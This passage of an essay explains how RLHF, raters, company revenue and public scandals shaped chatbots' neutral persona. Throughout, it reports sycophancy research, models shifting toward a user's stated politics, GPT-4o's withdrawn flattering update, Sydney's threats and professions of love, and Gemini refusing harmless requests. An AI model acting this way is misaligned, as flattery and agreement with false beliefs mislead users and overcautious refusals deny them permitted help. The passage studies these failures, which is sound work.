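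In the last stage, the language model answers more prompts, and the researchers adjust it to earn higher scores. A model that pursues the score alone can drift into text that the reward model overrates. They therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model, and maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the probability that the model in training gives to y, and π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave to it. β sets how large the penalty is for moving away from the starting model. On average, the penalty equals β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that Anthropic used when it trained its assistant prompt into a model. OpenAI's full version also includes some ordinary text prediction to preserve the model's other abilities.

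Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal solution to this problem. In OpenAI's notation, the trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ).

RLHF therefore reweights answers that the starting model could already give, and it can do so drastically. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and raters prefer one of them by 55 per cent to 45. The gap between their scores is then only 0.2, but at OpenAI's β of 0.02 the ideal solution favours the preferred answer by more than 20,000 to one. Real training may stop far short of the ideal, but a slight preference among raters can still lead a model to give the preferred answer almost every time.

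### InstructGPT's raters

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It chose them partly by how often they agreed with its researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers, with a flexible cutoff of 75 per cent. Of the 19 who answered a demographic survey, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. The raters on an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), were more likely to be White and American.

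For the final evaluations, OpenAI told the raters to look for helpful, truthful and harmless answers, and to value clear language and mark down rambling. If a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise rather than say "It's not totally clear". In borderline cases, the raters were to ask which answer they would "rather receive from a customer assistant". They also marked whether each answer expressed an opinion, expressed a moral judgment or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. Earlier, while collecting the training data, OpenAI had told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness.

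The instructions printed in the paper describe a good service worker and include no request to give both sides of a political question. Consistent with this, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time and found them more suitable for a customer assistant. But answers expressing opinions or moral judgments were too rare for the researchers to detect any change in them. InstructGPT is therefore good evidence that ratings can produce a professional manner, but it provides almost no evidence about political balance.

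The familiar chatbot habit of hedging seems to have been partly an accident. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately because of unknowns such as the ball's size, its density and its distance from the pumpkin. It then offered several possible outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about the limits of one's knowledge. The raters probably rewarded hedging in general, and the reward model learned to do the same.

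Other raters shared the 40 contractors' preference for this manner. OpenAI hired a second group that had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, and these raters preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group did. However, both groups came from the same two suppliers, and Ouyang and colleagues leave open what happens on questions where people disagree.

### Whether averaging over raters produces balance

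In RLHF, the reward model is given the prompt and the answer but not the rater's identity, so it has to give each answer one score for all raters. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, with enough comparisons spread evenly over the possible answers, these scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that adds up how often voters prefer each option to each of the others. Pooling ratings this way does not necessarily make a model neutral by cancelling out the preferences of left-wing and right-wing raters.

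Suppose there are three answers to the minimum-wage question: one in favour of a rise, one against, and one balanced. Fifty-five per cent of raters favour a rise and 45 per cent oppose it. Every rater ranks their own side's answer first, the balanced answer second and the opposing answer last. An answer's points are the share of raters who prefer it to one of the other two answers plus the share who prefer it to the other.

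| Answer | Against its first rival | Against its second rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour of a rise | 0.55 (balanced) | 0.55 (against a rise) | 1.10 |
| Balanced | 0.45 (in favour) | 0.55 (against a rise) | 1.00 |
| Against a rise | 0.45 (in favour) | 0.45 (balanced) | 0.90 |

The majority's one-sided answer scores higher than the balanced answer, 1.10 to 1.00, although no rater ranks the balanced answer last. The balanced answer scores 1.00 however the raters divide, so any majority is enough to beat it. In this example, RLHF trains the model to argue for the majority's side rather than balance the two.

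When raters choose the better of two responses, their choice doesn't show how strongly they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but deprives poorer students of information they badly need. Users would be better off on average if the chatbot included the grants, but there is no way to tell this from the comparisons.

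Ratings on a scale can. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, had Americans rate AI answers on contested issues and converted their approval to a scale from 0 to 1. Balanced answers averaged 0.68 from people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 from those on the liberal side. Answers arguing the liberal side averaged 0.47 and 0.75. If a share p of the raters is liberal, the average approval is

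balanced answer: 0.68 + 0.01p
liberal answer: 0.47 + 0.28p

With 55 per cent liberals, the balanced answer averages 0.69 and the liberal answer 0.62. Liberals lose 0.06 when they get the balanced answer instead of the liberal one, while conservatives gain 0.21. The balanced answer therefore wins until the liberal share of raters, p, reaches 0.21/0.27, or about 78 per cent. The figures for conservative answers are almost a mirror image and give the same threshold. Averaging takes into account the difference in size between the loss and the gain, which the Borda example ignores.

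Real ratings probably fall between the two calculations. The Borda example assumes that raters always choose the answer they prefer, even if they only slightly prefer it, but people are less consistent when two answers seem about equally good. Suppose liberals chose the liberal answer over the balanced one only 60 per cent of the time, while conservatives chose the balanced one over the liberal one 80 per cent of the time. With 55 per cent liberals, the balanced answer would win 58 per cent of these comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a related result, that comparisons rank answers in the same order as average approval would if the random variation in people's judgments is the same for every answer. People also feel more strongly about some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26 per cent when a balanced answer replaced one that took their side, so a smaller majority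 could be enough for a one-sided answer to beat the balanced one.

The company's instructions may matter even more than the mix of raters. In the Borda example, the balanced answer wins if just one rater in fifteen on each side follows an instruction to put it first. A company that wants balance therefore doesn't need a politically representative set of raters, as long as a modest number of them follow the instruction. Raters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 45 per cent minority all ranked the balanced answer first, that answer would win by 1.45 to 1.10, and the minority would avoid the answer it liked least.

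So whether pooling ratings produces neutrality depends on how strongly raters feel, who they are and what the company asks of them.

### A narrower range of answers

Ratings may have done more to make answers sound alike. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a "typicality bias" in which raters prefer familiar text to novel text. A rater with dozens of answers to read may trust the one that looks like an encyclopedia entry or a helpful email. Training then makes such answers far more common than they were in the starting model.

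Post-trained models have fewer ways of continuing a text than base models. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites a measurement by Yang and Holtzman in which the number of plausible next steps at each point fell from about 12 in base models to about 1.2 in post-trained models.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for the same narrowing in finished chatbots. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 out of 1. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

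Those similarity scores are less striking than they look. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, whereas any two answers to the same request share a topic and some vocabulary. Among pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent still scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. But nobody had collected human answers for comparison, and people asked for a metaphor about time might also tend to write about rivers. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent of the answers to that request compared time to a river. A minority compared it to a sculptor or a pickpocket, and changing the prompt reliably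 made answers more varied. Post-training had therefore made some ideas rare without removing them. Similarly, a system prompt can still bring out an opinionated persona in a neutral assistant.

Researchers also don't know how much of the narrowing comes from ratings. Because companies keep their training details private, Jiang and colleagues could not identify the cause, but they suggest shared data or text written by other models as possibilities. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which imitating written examples preserved variety and training on preferences reduced it. *Sample What You Say* (2026) instead cites a finding that models narrow at every stage of post-training, at least when asked to make a random choice, and it treats typicality bias as one proposed cause among several. In one case, researchers traced an open model's habit of writing about lighthouses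 and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

Raters' preference for familiar text can explain why a model keeps to one voice, but not why that voice became the neutral assistant's, since a newspaper columnist or a sports commentator would also be familiar to them. At OpenAI, the instructions led raters to think of a customer assistant.

### Where the opinions come from

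In an early study in 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with American opinion polls. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) summarises their finding that the leading models were closer to educated, liberal respondents than to the general public. Many people took such results as evidence that developers had put their own politics into their models.

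Some of the political lean in chatbots predates human ratings. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined the training text of openly available models. All the datasets leaned left, and the stances in them correlated strongly with the models' stances. This correlation was already present in most base models and persisted through post-training. In these models, post-training seems to have left an existing lean in place more than it created one.

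On international politics, however, *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) found that post-training often made models substantially less neutral. It compared base models with finished ones from seven developers. In six cases, post-training moved the model's answers on geopolitical questions in the direction associated with the developer's country or region. Post-training includes more than RLHF, so raters may not be responsible for the whole shift. But a procedure that itself favoured neutrality should not have pulled models from different countries towards different national positions.

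### The reward for agreement

Raters also tend to reward agreement. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues studied human preferences that Anthropic had collected for training. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), they found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes made models sacrifice truth for agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering.

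Shapira and colleagues derived the conditions under which RLHF makes this worse. They define sycophancy more narrowly than usual, as agreeing with a false belief that the user has expressed or implied. Let w be the weight exp(r/β) by which training multiplies an answer's probability. Sycophancy rises if agreeing answers have a higher average weight than correcting ones. For example, suppose the starting model agrees with a mistaken user in 30 per cent of its answers, and agreeing answers have twice the average weight. The new share is

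(0.3 × 2) / (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1) = 46 per cent.

If the starting model was reliable on the subject and agreed only 1 per cent of the time, the same weights would raise the share to about 2 per cent. The danger is therefore greatest where a model's answers vary, as they are likely to on contested political questions. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, reward models often scored agreement above correction, and models shifted in the direction the scores predicted. They propose subtracting a small penalty for agreement from the reward.

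The theorem covers any measurable trait of an answer, including even-handedness. RLHF can make a model more even-handed or more partisan, depending on which kind of answer raters score higher.

Once a model can infer which side a user is on, agreeing with the user can earn a higher rating than giving a balanced answer. In Stray and colleagues' data, a balanced answer scored 0.68 with conservatives and 0.69 with liberals. A model that gave each user their own side's answer would have scored 0.74 and 0.75. Balance has an advantage only when the model has to give everyone the same answer. A user who mentions owning a restaurant gives the model a clue about which answer to the minimum-wage question would please her, and the reward model gets the same clue.

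Törnberg and Schimmel tested how much such clues matter. In April 2026 they gave six models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, multiple-choice questions from two political quizzes and a series of opinion polls, and recorded 30,990 answers. All six leaned left by default. They were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 70 to 77 per cent of the 500 poll questions that most divided Americans by party. The researchers then added one sentence to each question: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent, and every model was then closer to Republicans on most questions.

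A matching sentence from a "progressive Democrat" raised the share only to between 85 and 93 per cent. By the researchers' main measure, the models' answers shifted about eight times as far for the Republican as for the Democrat. Törnberg and Schimmel think the models were already adapting to a questioner they inferred was left-leaning. When the questioner gave no identity and the models were asked which answer that person wanted to hear, they named the Democrats' preferred option 75 per cent of the time. When asked who was probably asking, they nearly always guessed a researcher, pollster or academic.

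Trying to please an academic questioner probably explains only part of the models' default left lean. In a smaller test, the questioner claimed to be an ordinary American, a student doing civics homework or a retiree who had received the survey by post. If that were the main cause, the retiree should have got noticeably more conservative answers, but none of the three identities moved the answers even a tenth as much as the Republican one did. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that part of the Republican shift almost certainly came from some models reading "As a conservative Republican" as a request to answer like one. They did not test base models, so the experiment cannot show that RLHF caused the shift. It does show that a model can lean left in an audit and still give conservative answers to someone who claims to be conservative.

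None of this resembles the persona that companies describe. OpenAI's rules forbid a model from echoing a user's political views unasked, but a model trained only to please its raters might well do so. On this point, companies have had to work against the behavior that raters reward.

### Chosen or transmitted

RLHF came early enough that it could have shaped the default persona, because OpenAI used it on InstructGPT before releasing ChatGPT. But human ratings have favoured other personas when companies asked raters a different question. Facebook asked raters to choose a partner for a long conversation, and they preferred BlenderBot, which claimed to have pets. OpenAI asked its raters which answer they would want from a customer assistant, and they favoured careful, professional answers. The two companies also used different raters, but that alone probably doesn't explain the different preferences.

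Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of OpenAI's researchers as well as those of its contractors. The researchers did more to teach contractors a shared standard than to poll them for their own opinions. They wrote the instructions, screened out contractors who disagreed with them too often, and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. For most comparisons, they collected only one contractor's judgment.

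The manner doesn't seem to require human raters either. Claude's manner closely resembles GPT's, although Anthropic's character training did not use human ratings. Krishna and colleagues call the resemblance among chatbots "overdetermined", meaning it has more causes than it needs. Companies train on similar text, hire raters from overlapping pools and work under similar safety constraints. Shared raters could help spread a persona between companies, although Krishna and colleagues did not measure the overlap.

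RLHF therefore mostly passed on a choice that companies had made elsewhere, and did so imperfectly. An instruction about humility led the model to hedge even when asked about a pumpkin. RLHF probably also reduced the variety of answers, and it pushed models towards flattery, which nobody had intended. OpenAI set the standard of the customer assistant. It was already selling access to its models, and customers had written about four-fifths of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model.

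## Customers, revenue and public failures

OpenAI opened its API to developers in June 2020, more than two years before it released ChatGPT, so a commercial explanation of ChatGPT's neutral persona at least fits the dates. A company that sells one model to businesses with opposing politics has a reason to keep the default neutral, and so does a company that fears embarrassment over what its chatbot says.

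### One model, many customers

Training a leading model is very expensive, but the cost is the same whether one business uses it or a hundred thousand do. Companies therefore sell the same model as widely as they can, without knowing what their customers will build. A shop might use it to handle returns and a hospital to summarise records. In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI acknowledges that a model used through the API cannot detect whether there is a user separate from the developer.

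Suppose such a model supported a higher minimum wage by default. A trade union could use it unchanged, and a restaurant lobby could reverse the model's position with a line in the system prompt. With a neutral default, both would have to add a line, so these two customers give the company little reason to prefer neutrality. Customers such as banks, airlines and schools give it a stronger reason, because they don't want to discuss the minimum wage and would never think to write an instruction about it. If the default were partisan, a bank might first learn of the chatbot's position when a client complained. A neutral default requires extra work only from customers who want to take a side, and those customers will know to add an instruction.

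OpenAI gives similar reasons. It says that written defaults make a model's behaviour more predictable while leaving developers free to change them. Because it expects AI to become something like basic internet infrastructure, it limits the rules that nobody can override. It also gives developers broad latitude, trusting that those who restrict their users too much will be "less competitive in an open market".

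OpenAI faces the same competition. A model that refused every political question would offend few people, but it would be of little use to a newspaper, a civics teacher or a policy consultancy. Many business customers pay for each use, so the company also earns very little from a refusal. A company that wants to sell to everyone therefore has reason to offer a model that helps with political work without taking sides unprompted.

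This argument depends on the customers having mixed politics. Gab, whose users mostly lean the same way, loses little by advertising its chatbot Arya as conservative. The argument also hardly explains citations, and only partly explains the restrained manner. A bank would not want a chatbot that uses slang, but it might well want one that is warmer than a consultant.

### Contracts, subscriptions and advertising

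Anthropic depends most heavily on businesses, which provided about 80 per cent of its revenue according to a June 2026 estimate in PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* gives a forecast that only 5.4 per cent of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6 per cent for ChatGPT and 27.4 per cent for Gemini. Fried's *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that nearly 2,000 customers pay Anthropic at least $1 million a year, and that the five largest accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Many customers pay by usage and have made no commitment beyond the current year. Nearly half of the revenue from January to June came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where a dissatisfied customer can easily find another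 company's model.

These customers arrived too late to have shaped Anthropic's original assistant. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, gives 2023 as the company's first year of commercial sales, two years after its researchers wrote their prompt. Revenue was $41 million that year, $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first six months of 2026. Over the same period, Anthropic changed its assistant from a character that was open about its leanings to one that kept them private, as a civil servant would. Business customers would have welcomed that change, but Anthropic has not said that they caused it, and political pressure on AI companies was growing at the same time.

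OpenAI has relied much more on individuals. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in October 2024 that consumer subscriptions brought in about three-quarters of its revenue. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* puts that year's revenue at $3.7 billion. A Chinese news item, 凤凰网's *【网通社快报】OpenAI企业业务收入超预期 成为主要收入来源* (2026), reports that OpenAI had expected a split of 60 per cent consumer to 40 per cent business in early 2026, and that by August business revenue was ahead. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that business customers provided more than half of revenue in the third quarter. Most of OpenAI's money therefore came from individuals when it wrote its rule on objectivity, in or before May 2024, though business sales may still have encouraged the rule.

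A growing share of business revenue also comes from uses unrelated to politics. Blake attributes OpenAI's recent business growth partly to coding tools. Firms that buy a model to write software care whether the code runs, and they will probably never see the model's answers to political questions such as whether to raise the minimum wage. They reward reliability and a concise, professional manner.

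Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, and every message costs the company money to answer, so the company doesn't directly profit from long conversations. It does profit from renewals, and people renew because they like a chatbot as well as because it is useful. Unlike a bank, an individual subscriber has no politically mixed clientele to worry about, so she might be happy with a chatbot that always took her side.

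Advertising gives a company a reason to keep users chatting, since more messages leave room for more advertisements. It also gives the company a reason to make its chatbot bland, because few brands want to appear beside an argument about abortion. When OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised that advertisers would not influence answers, and it barred advertisements near sensitive topics, including politics. A company can therefore satisfy advertisers by keeping their advertisements away from political conversations, however one-sided those conversations are.

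The source of a company's revenue doesn't predict how balanced its models are. Google and Meta both get most of their revenue from advertising, yet in Anthropic's 2025 comparison Gemini scored highest for even-handedness and Llama 4 scored lowest. This is evidence against a simple rule that advertising leads to slanted models and contracts to balanced ones, though the comparison isn't clean, because Google also sells Gemini to businesses, whereas Meta gave Llama's weights away.

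### News agencies and independent newspapers

News agencies faced a similar problem in the nineteenth century. In *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (2006), Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin date the Associated Press (AP) to 1848, when major New York newspapers founded it to share the cost of getting news by telegraph. The AP came to supply papers that supported opposing parties. Each paper could add its own commentary to a plain report, but a report written for one party would have been of little use to the other's papers.

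Lawrence Gobright, the AP's Washington agent, told a congressional committee in February 1862 that his business was "merely to communicate facts". According to New America's *A Different Kind of AP History*, the committee was investigating how the AP had got around wartime censors, and the complaint may have come from newspapers that resented its good relations with officials. Gobright therefore had a reason to sound neutral. His testimony shows the reputation the AP wanted, but not necessarily how it reported.

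American newspapers were mostly partisan at the time. Gentzkow and colleagues used newspaper directories to trace the political affiliations of daily papers in up to 150 large cities. Their broad definition of "independent", unlike their narrow one, includes papers that called themselves independent-Republican or independent-Democratic.

| Independent papers' share | 1870 | 1920 |
|---|---|---|
| Of daily papers, broad definition | 11% | 62% |
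| Of daily papers, narrow definition | 11% | 40% |
| Of circulation, broad definition | 26% | 73% |
| Of circulation, narrow definition | 26% | 44% |

Gentzkow and colleagues think that the economics of publishing caused most of this change. In 1870 an owner might earn more by pleasing a local politician, who could provide printing contracts or a government job, than by selling papers and advertisements. Over the next 40 years the price of newsprint fell by about four-fifths, and printing presses became far faster. National newspaper subscriptions rose from 2.6 million in 1870 to 33 million in 1920, and advertising grew from half of newspapers' income in 1880 to 64 per cent in 1910. Readers became worth more to owners than political patrons, so a paper that wanted all the readers in a city had to avoid insulting supporters of either party.

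City-level figures partly support this account. Independent papers gained circulation fastest in the cities that grew fastest, but population growth explains only about a third of the total increase. Petrova (2009) found that papers were more likely to be independent where advertising revenue was higher. To test whether advertising was the cause, she used local regulations on outdoor advertising and newspaper distribution, which affected advertising rates, and got similar results.

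*Measuring the Partisan Behavior of U.S. Newspapers, 1880 to 1980* (2024) is the main challenge to this account. Hirano and Snyder measured how much attention each paper gave to its own party's people and events, instead of relying on how the paper labeled itself. Partisanship fell almost as much between 1920 and 1980 as between 1880 and 1920. Population and wealth, their rough measures of the advertising market, explained only a small part of the fall, and the spread of radio and television had no significant effect. Economic and political factors together explained noticeably more. They also cite a rival theory that journalists came to value objectivity as a professional standard. If that theory is right, then by analogy the beliefs of the researchers who wrote the chatbot's character would matter more, and customers less.

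Newspapers also adopted a calm tone more fully than they adopted balanced coverage. Gentzkow and colleagues compared coverage of two scandals involving Republican politicians. In 1872 the news broke that a congressman had sold cheap shares in the railway construction company Crédit Mobilier to other politicians. Republican papers used "lie" or a synonym an average of about 1.6 times in the first two paragraphs of each article. Fifty years later, during the Teapot Dome scandal over government oil leases, the researchers found practically no such language in any paper. Yet three Republican papers printed nothing about the leases for more than two weeks after the story broke. Hirano and Snyder found tentative evidence that partisan differences in tone faded before differences in the amount of coverage. A chatbot could likewise keep a restrained tone while leaving out inconvenient studies.

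The comparison with chatbots fails in two ways. Unlike newspapers, AI companies started without party patrons, so they needed no incentive to give them up. Developers also rarely see an answer before the user does, so a neutral default is more valuable to them than it was to newspaper editors, who read AP dispatches before printing them.

The most important difference between newspapers and chatbots is that a chatbot writes a new answer for each person. A newspaper had to print the same front page for everyone in the city, so appealing to readers of both parties meant writing something both could accept. A chatbot company could win the same mixed audience without being neutral, by pleasing each side separately. The need for a mass audience therefore explains why a chatbot should not be publicly partisan, but not why it should decline to agree with each user in private.

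### Blame for a chatbot's words

Many readers hold Microsoft responsible when its chatbot writes an insult, because the company built the system that produced the words. Few would blame it for an insulting letter that someone typed in Word, and companies do not usually get the blame for everything people write with their software.

Chatbots answer so many prompts that some embarrassing answers are inevitable. OpenAI said in July 2025 that people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day. It has estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of responses showed political bias, which at that volume could still mean up to 250,000 a day. Users can share a screenshot of any of these, and they rarely share the dull answers. A company that cares more about avoiding terrible answers than improving average ones will therefore give up some charm.

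OpenAI has been fairly open about this motive. Its May 2024 Model Spec listed "reflect well on OpenAI" as one of the model's three general objectives. A commentary, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, suggested treating this objective as a constraint, so that the assistant would help people as long as doing so would not reflect poorly on the company. The October 2025 Model Spec is closer to that approach, saying that OpenAI must keep its "license to operate" by protecting itself from "legal and reputational harm".

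Five public failures show what companies did when a veto came too late.

| Chatbot | What the design allowed | What it produced | Company's first response | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (Microsoft, March 2016) | Learning from strangers on Twitter | Racist and political abuse | Withdrew it within a day | A successor, Zo, that avoided politics |
| BlenderBot 3 (Meta, August 2022) | Opinions, web search and learning from users | Insults to Meta's chief executive, and false claims about the 2020 election | Defended the demonstration within days | Little; the chatbot stayed online |
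| Galactica (Meta, November 2022) | Scientific articles with references | Confident nonsense and invented papers | Withdrew the demonstration within three days | The model remained available to researchers |
| Bing's "Sydney" (Microsoft, February 2023) | Long, emotional conversations | Threats and declarations of love | Limited conversations ten days after launch | Short sessions, then a choice of tones |
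| Gemini's images (Google, February 2024) | Varying people's ethnicity without being asked | Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms | Stopped making images of people within days of the outcry | Such images returned about six months later |

Microsoft deliberately gave Tay a personality. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes Tay as a chatbot designed to be amusing and to mimic a good-natured young American woman. Harvard D3's *TayTweets with Trolls* adds that Tay used other people's replies to refine its model of conversation, which let hostile users teach it. Within hours, it was repeating their abuse and producing its own.

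Microsoft at first blamed a coordinated effort by some users, which was broadly true but satisfied few people. Tay had launched on a Wednesday, and by that Friday the company's head of research, Peter Lee, had apologised, as Vanian (2016) reports in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Lee wrote that the tweets "do not represent who we are or what we stand for", a disclaimer Microsoft needed because its own chatbot had posted them. Tay's successor, Zo, released that December, tried to change the subject whenever politics or religion came up, much as Alexa and Siri did.

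Meta responded differently to BlenderBot 3. The chatbot told the BBC that Mark Zuckerberg exploited people for money, and told other users that Donald Trump was still president. Meta had made users confirm that they understood the chatbot was a research demonstration and could make untrue or offensive statements. The company said that such responses were painful to see but that public tests were necessary. It also reported that participants had flagged only 0.11 per cent of the chatbot's messages as inappropriate, though screenshots still spread. A company that can present a chatbot as an experiment evidently has more freedom to let it misbehave than one selling a product.

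Galactica fits poorly with the theory that scandals produced the neutral manner, because it already had that manner. Meta trained it on scientific text, and it wrote in the even tone of an encyclopedia, with references. Users soon got it to write an article about the history of bears in space. Scientists were alarmed because the nonsense sounded authoritative, so the composed tone made the failure worse. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two weeks after Meta took the Galactica demo down. ChatGPT also invented facts and references, but people were far more forgiving. Its frequent warnings and refusals may have helped. People may also have judged Galactica more harshly because Meta had offered it as a tool for scientists, who have little use for an unreliable one.

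The problem with Sydney, Microsoft's chatbot, was its personality. According to leaked instructions, Microsoft told it to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging" and to avoid controversy. In a two-hour conversation, it told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model. The day after Roose's article appeared, the company limited each conversation to five turns, and the chatbot began to end discussions of its feelings. Two weeks later, Microsoft let users choose between "creative", "balanced" and "precise" styles, with "balanced" as the default.

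Gemini's failure came from an attempt to avoid stereotypes. Image generators had often repeated them, for example by drawing doctors as white men, so Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those for historical figures. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. He called the results "embarrassing and wrong". They offended American conservatives, who saw them as evidence of the company's politics.

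In these cases, the companies' quick remedies were to withdraw the product, shorten conversations or refuse a category of request. No company responded by teaching its chatbot to present both sides of an argument. The remedies they chose make a chatbot more restrained and sometimes less useful, and probably explain part of the persona's caution.

Sydney and the Gemini images came after ChatGPT, so they could only have reinforced its manner. Tay came early enough to have shaped it, but Microsoft still asked for an entertaining chatbot seven years later. Even a very costly error may not change a product quickly. In February 2023 Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on the day that Reuters reported that an advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope. Google released Bard the following month, still without links to sources.

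### The charge that ChatGPT was biased

Criticism of ChatGPT's politics put more direct pressure on OpenAI to be even-handed. The researcher David Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests, and 14 of them placed it on the left. In the most widely shared example, users showed at the start of February 2023 that ChatGPT would write a poem admiring Joe Biden but declined to write one admiring Donald Trump. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that ChatGPT had "shortcomings around bias".

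The embarrassing answer in this case was a refusal. It would have looked like ordinary caution on its own, but it looked like favouritism because the chatbot had written the Biden poem. Comparisons of this kind reveal whether a chatbot treats two sides differently, whatever it says to either of them, and Anthropic's later test with pairs of opposed requests measures much the same thing. A company can avoid this criticism by refusing both poems or writing both. Refusing both loses customers, so a company that needs its chatbot to be useful has reason to offer even-handed help.

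OpenAI replied on 16 February 2023 in a post called *How should AI systems be, and who should decide?* It accepted that many complaints were valid. It said its guidelines told reviewers, the people who rated and wrote answers for training, not to favour any political group, and it called any remaining biases "bugs, not features". It promised clearer instructions for reviewers and a way for users to customise ChatGPT within limits set by society. It warned that taking customisation too far would produce sycophantic AIs that amplify what people already believe.

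OpenAI published some of the guidelines with the post. On topics such as abortion, the assistant should offer to describe the views of different people and movements, and should not affiliate with a party or judge one group as good or bad. If a user asked for an argument for using more fossil fuels, the assistant should write one without qualifiers. The document is dated July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release.

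These are recognisably the rules of the 2024 Model Spec. OpenAI had asked for balance before the public accused it of bias, so the accusation cannot have prompted the policy. The instructions published with the InstructGPT paper contained no such rule, so OpenAI probably added it to its training between that work and the summer of 2022. By then OpenAI had been selling access to its models for two years and was preparing a chatbot for the general public. The company may have been thinking of its customers, its reputation or its principles, but the guidelines contain no explanation.

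The criticism affected how OpenAI enforced and explained its policy. The poem showed that written instructions to reviewers were not enough to make a model balanced. By October 2025, OpenAI was also publishing its own measurements of political bias.

### What engagement pays for

The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 suggests that revenue does not always reward companies for keeping their chatbots neutral. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Some testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the measurements looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it.

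The reaction to GPT-5 was a clearer sign of demand. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that they had lost a warmer companion. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days and then made GPT-5 friendlier. Some people clearly felt strongly, but the protest doesn't show how many. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Many of the others had probably just kept the default model.

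Both episodes concern warmth and praise more than politics, and a friendlier GPT-5 could still set out both sides of the minimum-wage debate. Agreeing with users is harder to reconcile with neutrality. A chatbot that praises a user's poor business plan to keep her happy could praise her politics for a similar reason, and Törnberg and Schimmel found that models move towards the views of a user who states a party.

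The companies also depend less on engagement than XiaoIce's developers, who measured success by the length of conversations. Anthropic sells no advertising, and OpenAI now earns most of its money from businesses. However, the great majority of ChatGPT's users pay nothing and bring in little revenue apart from advertising. OpenAI has a growing incentive to maximise these users' attention, even as its revenue shifts towards customers who want restraint. It can give the app its own system prompt, so the public chatbot may not be neutral even if the model it sells to banks is.

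Scandals have not pushed every company towards neutrality. xAI still markets Grok as willing to give opinions despite several scandals, and companion apps charge for chatbots that express affection. These firms risk embarrassing screenshots, as OpenAI does, but some of their customers want behaviour that would alarm a corporate customer such as a bank.

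## Lawsuits, regulation and government purchasing

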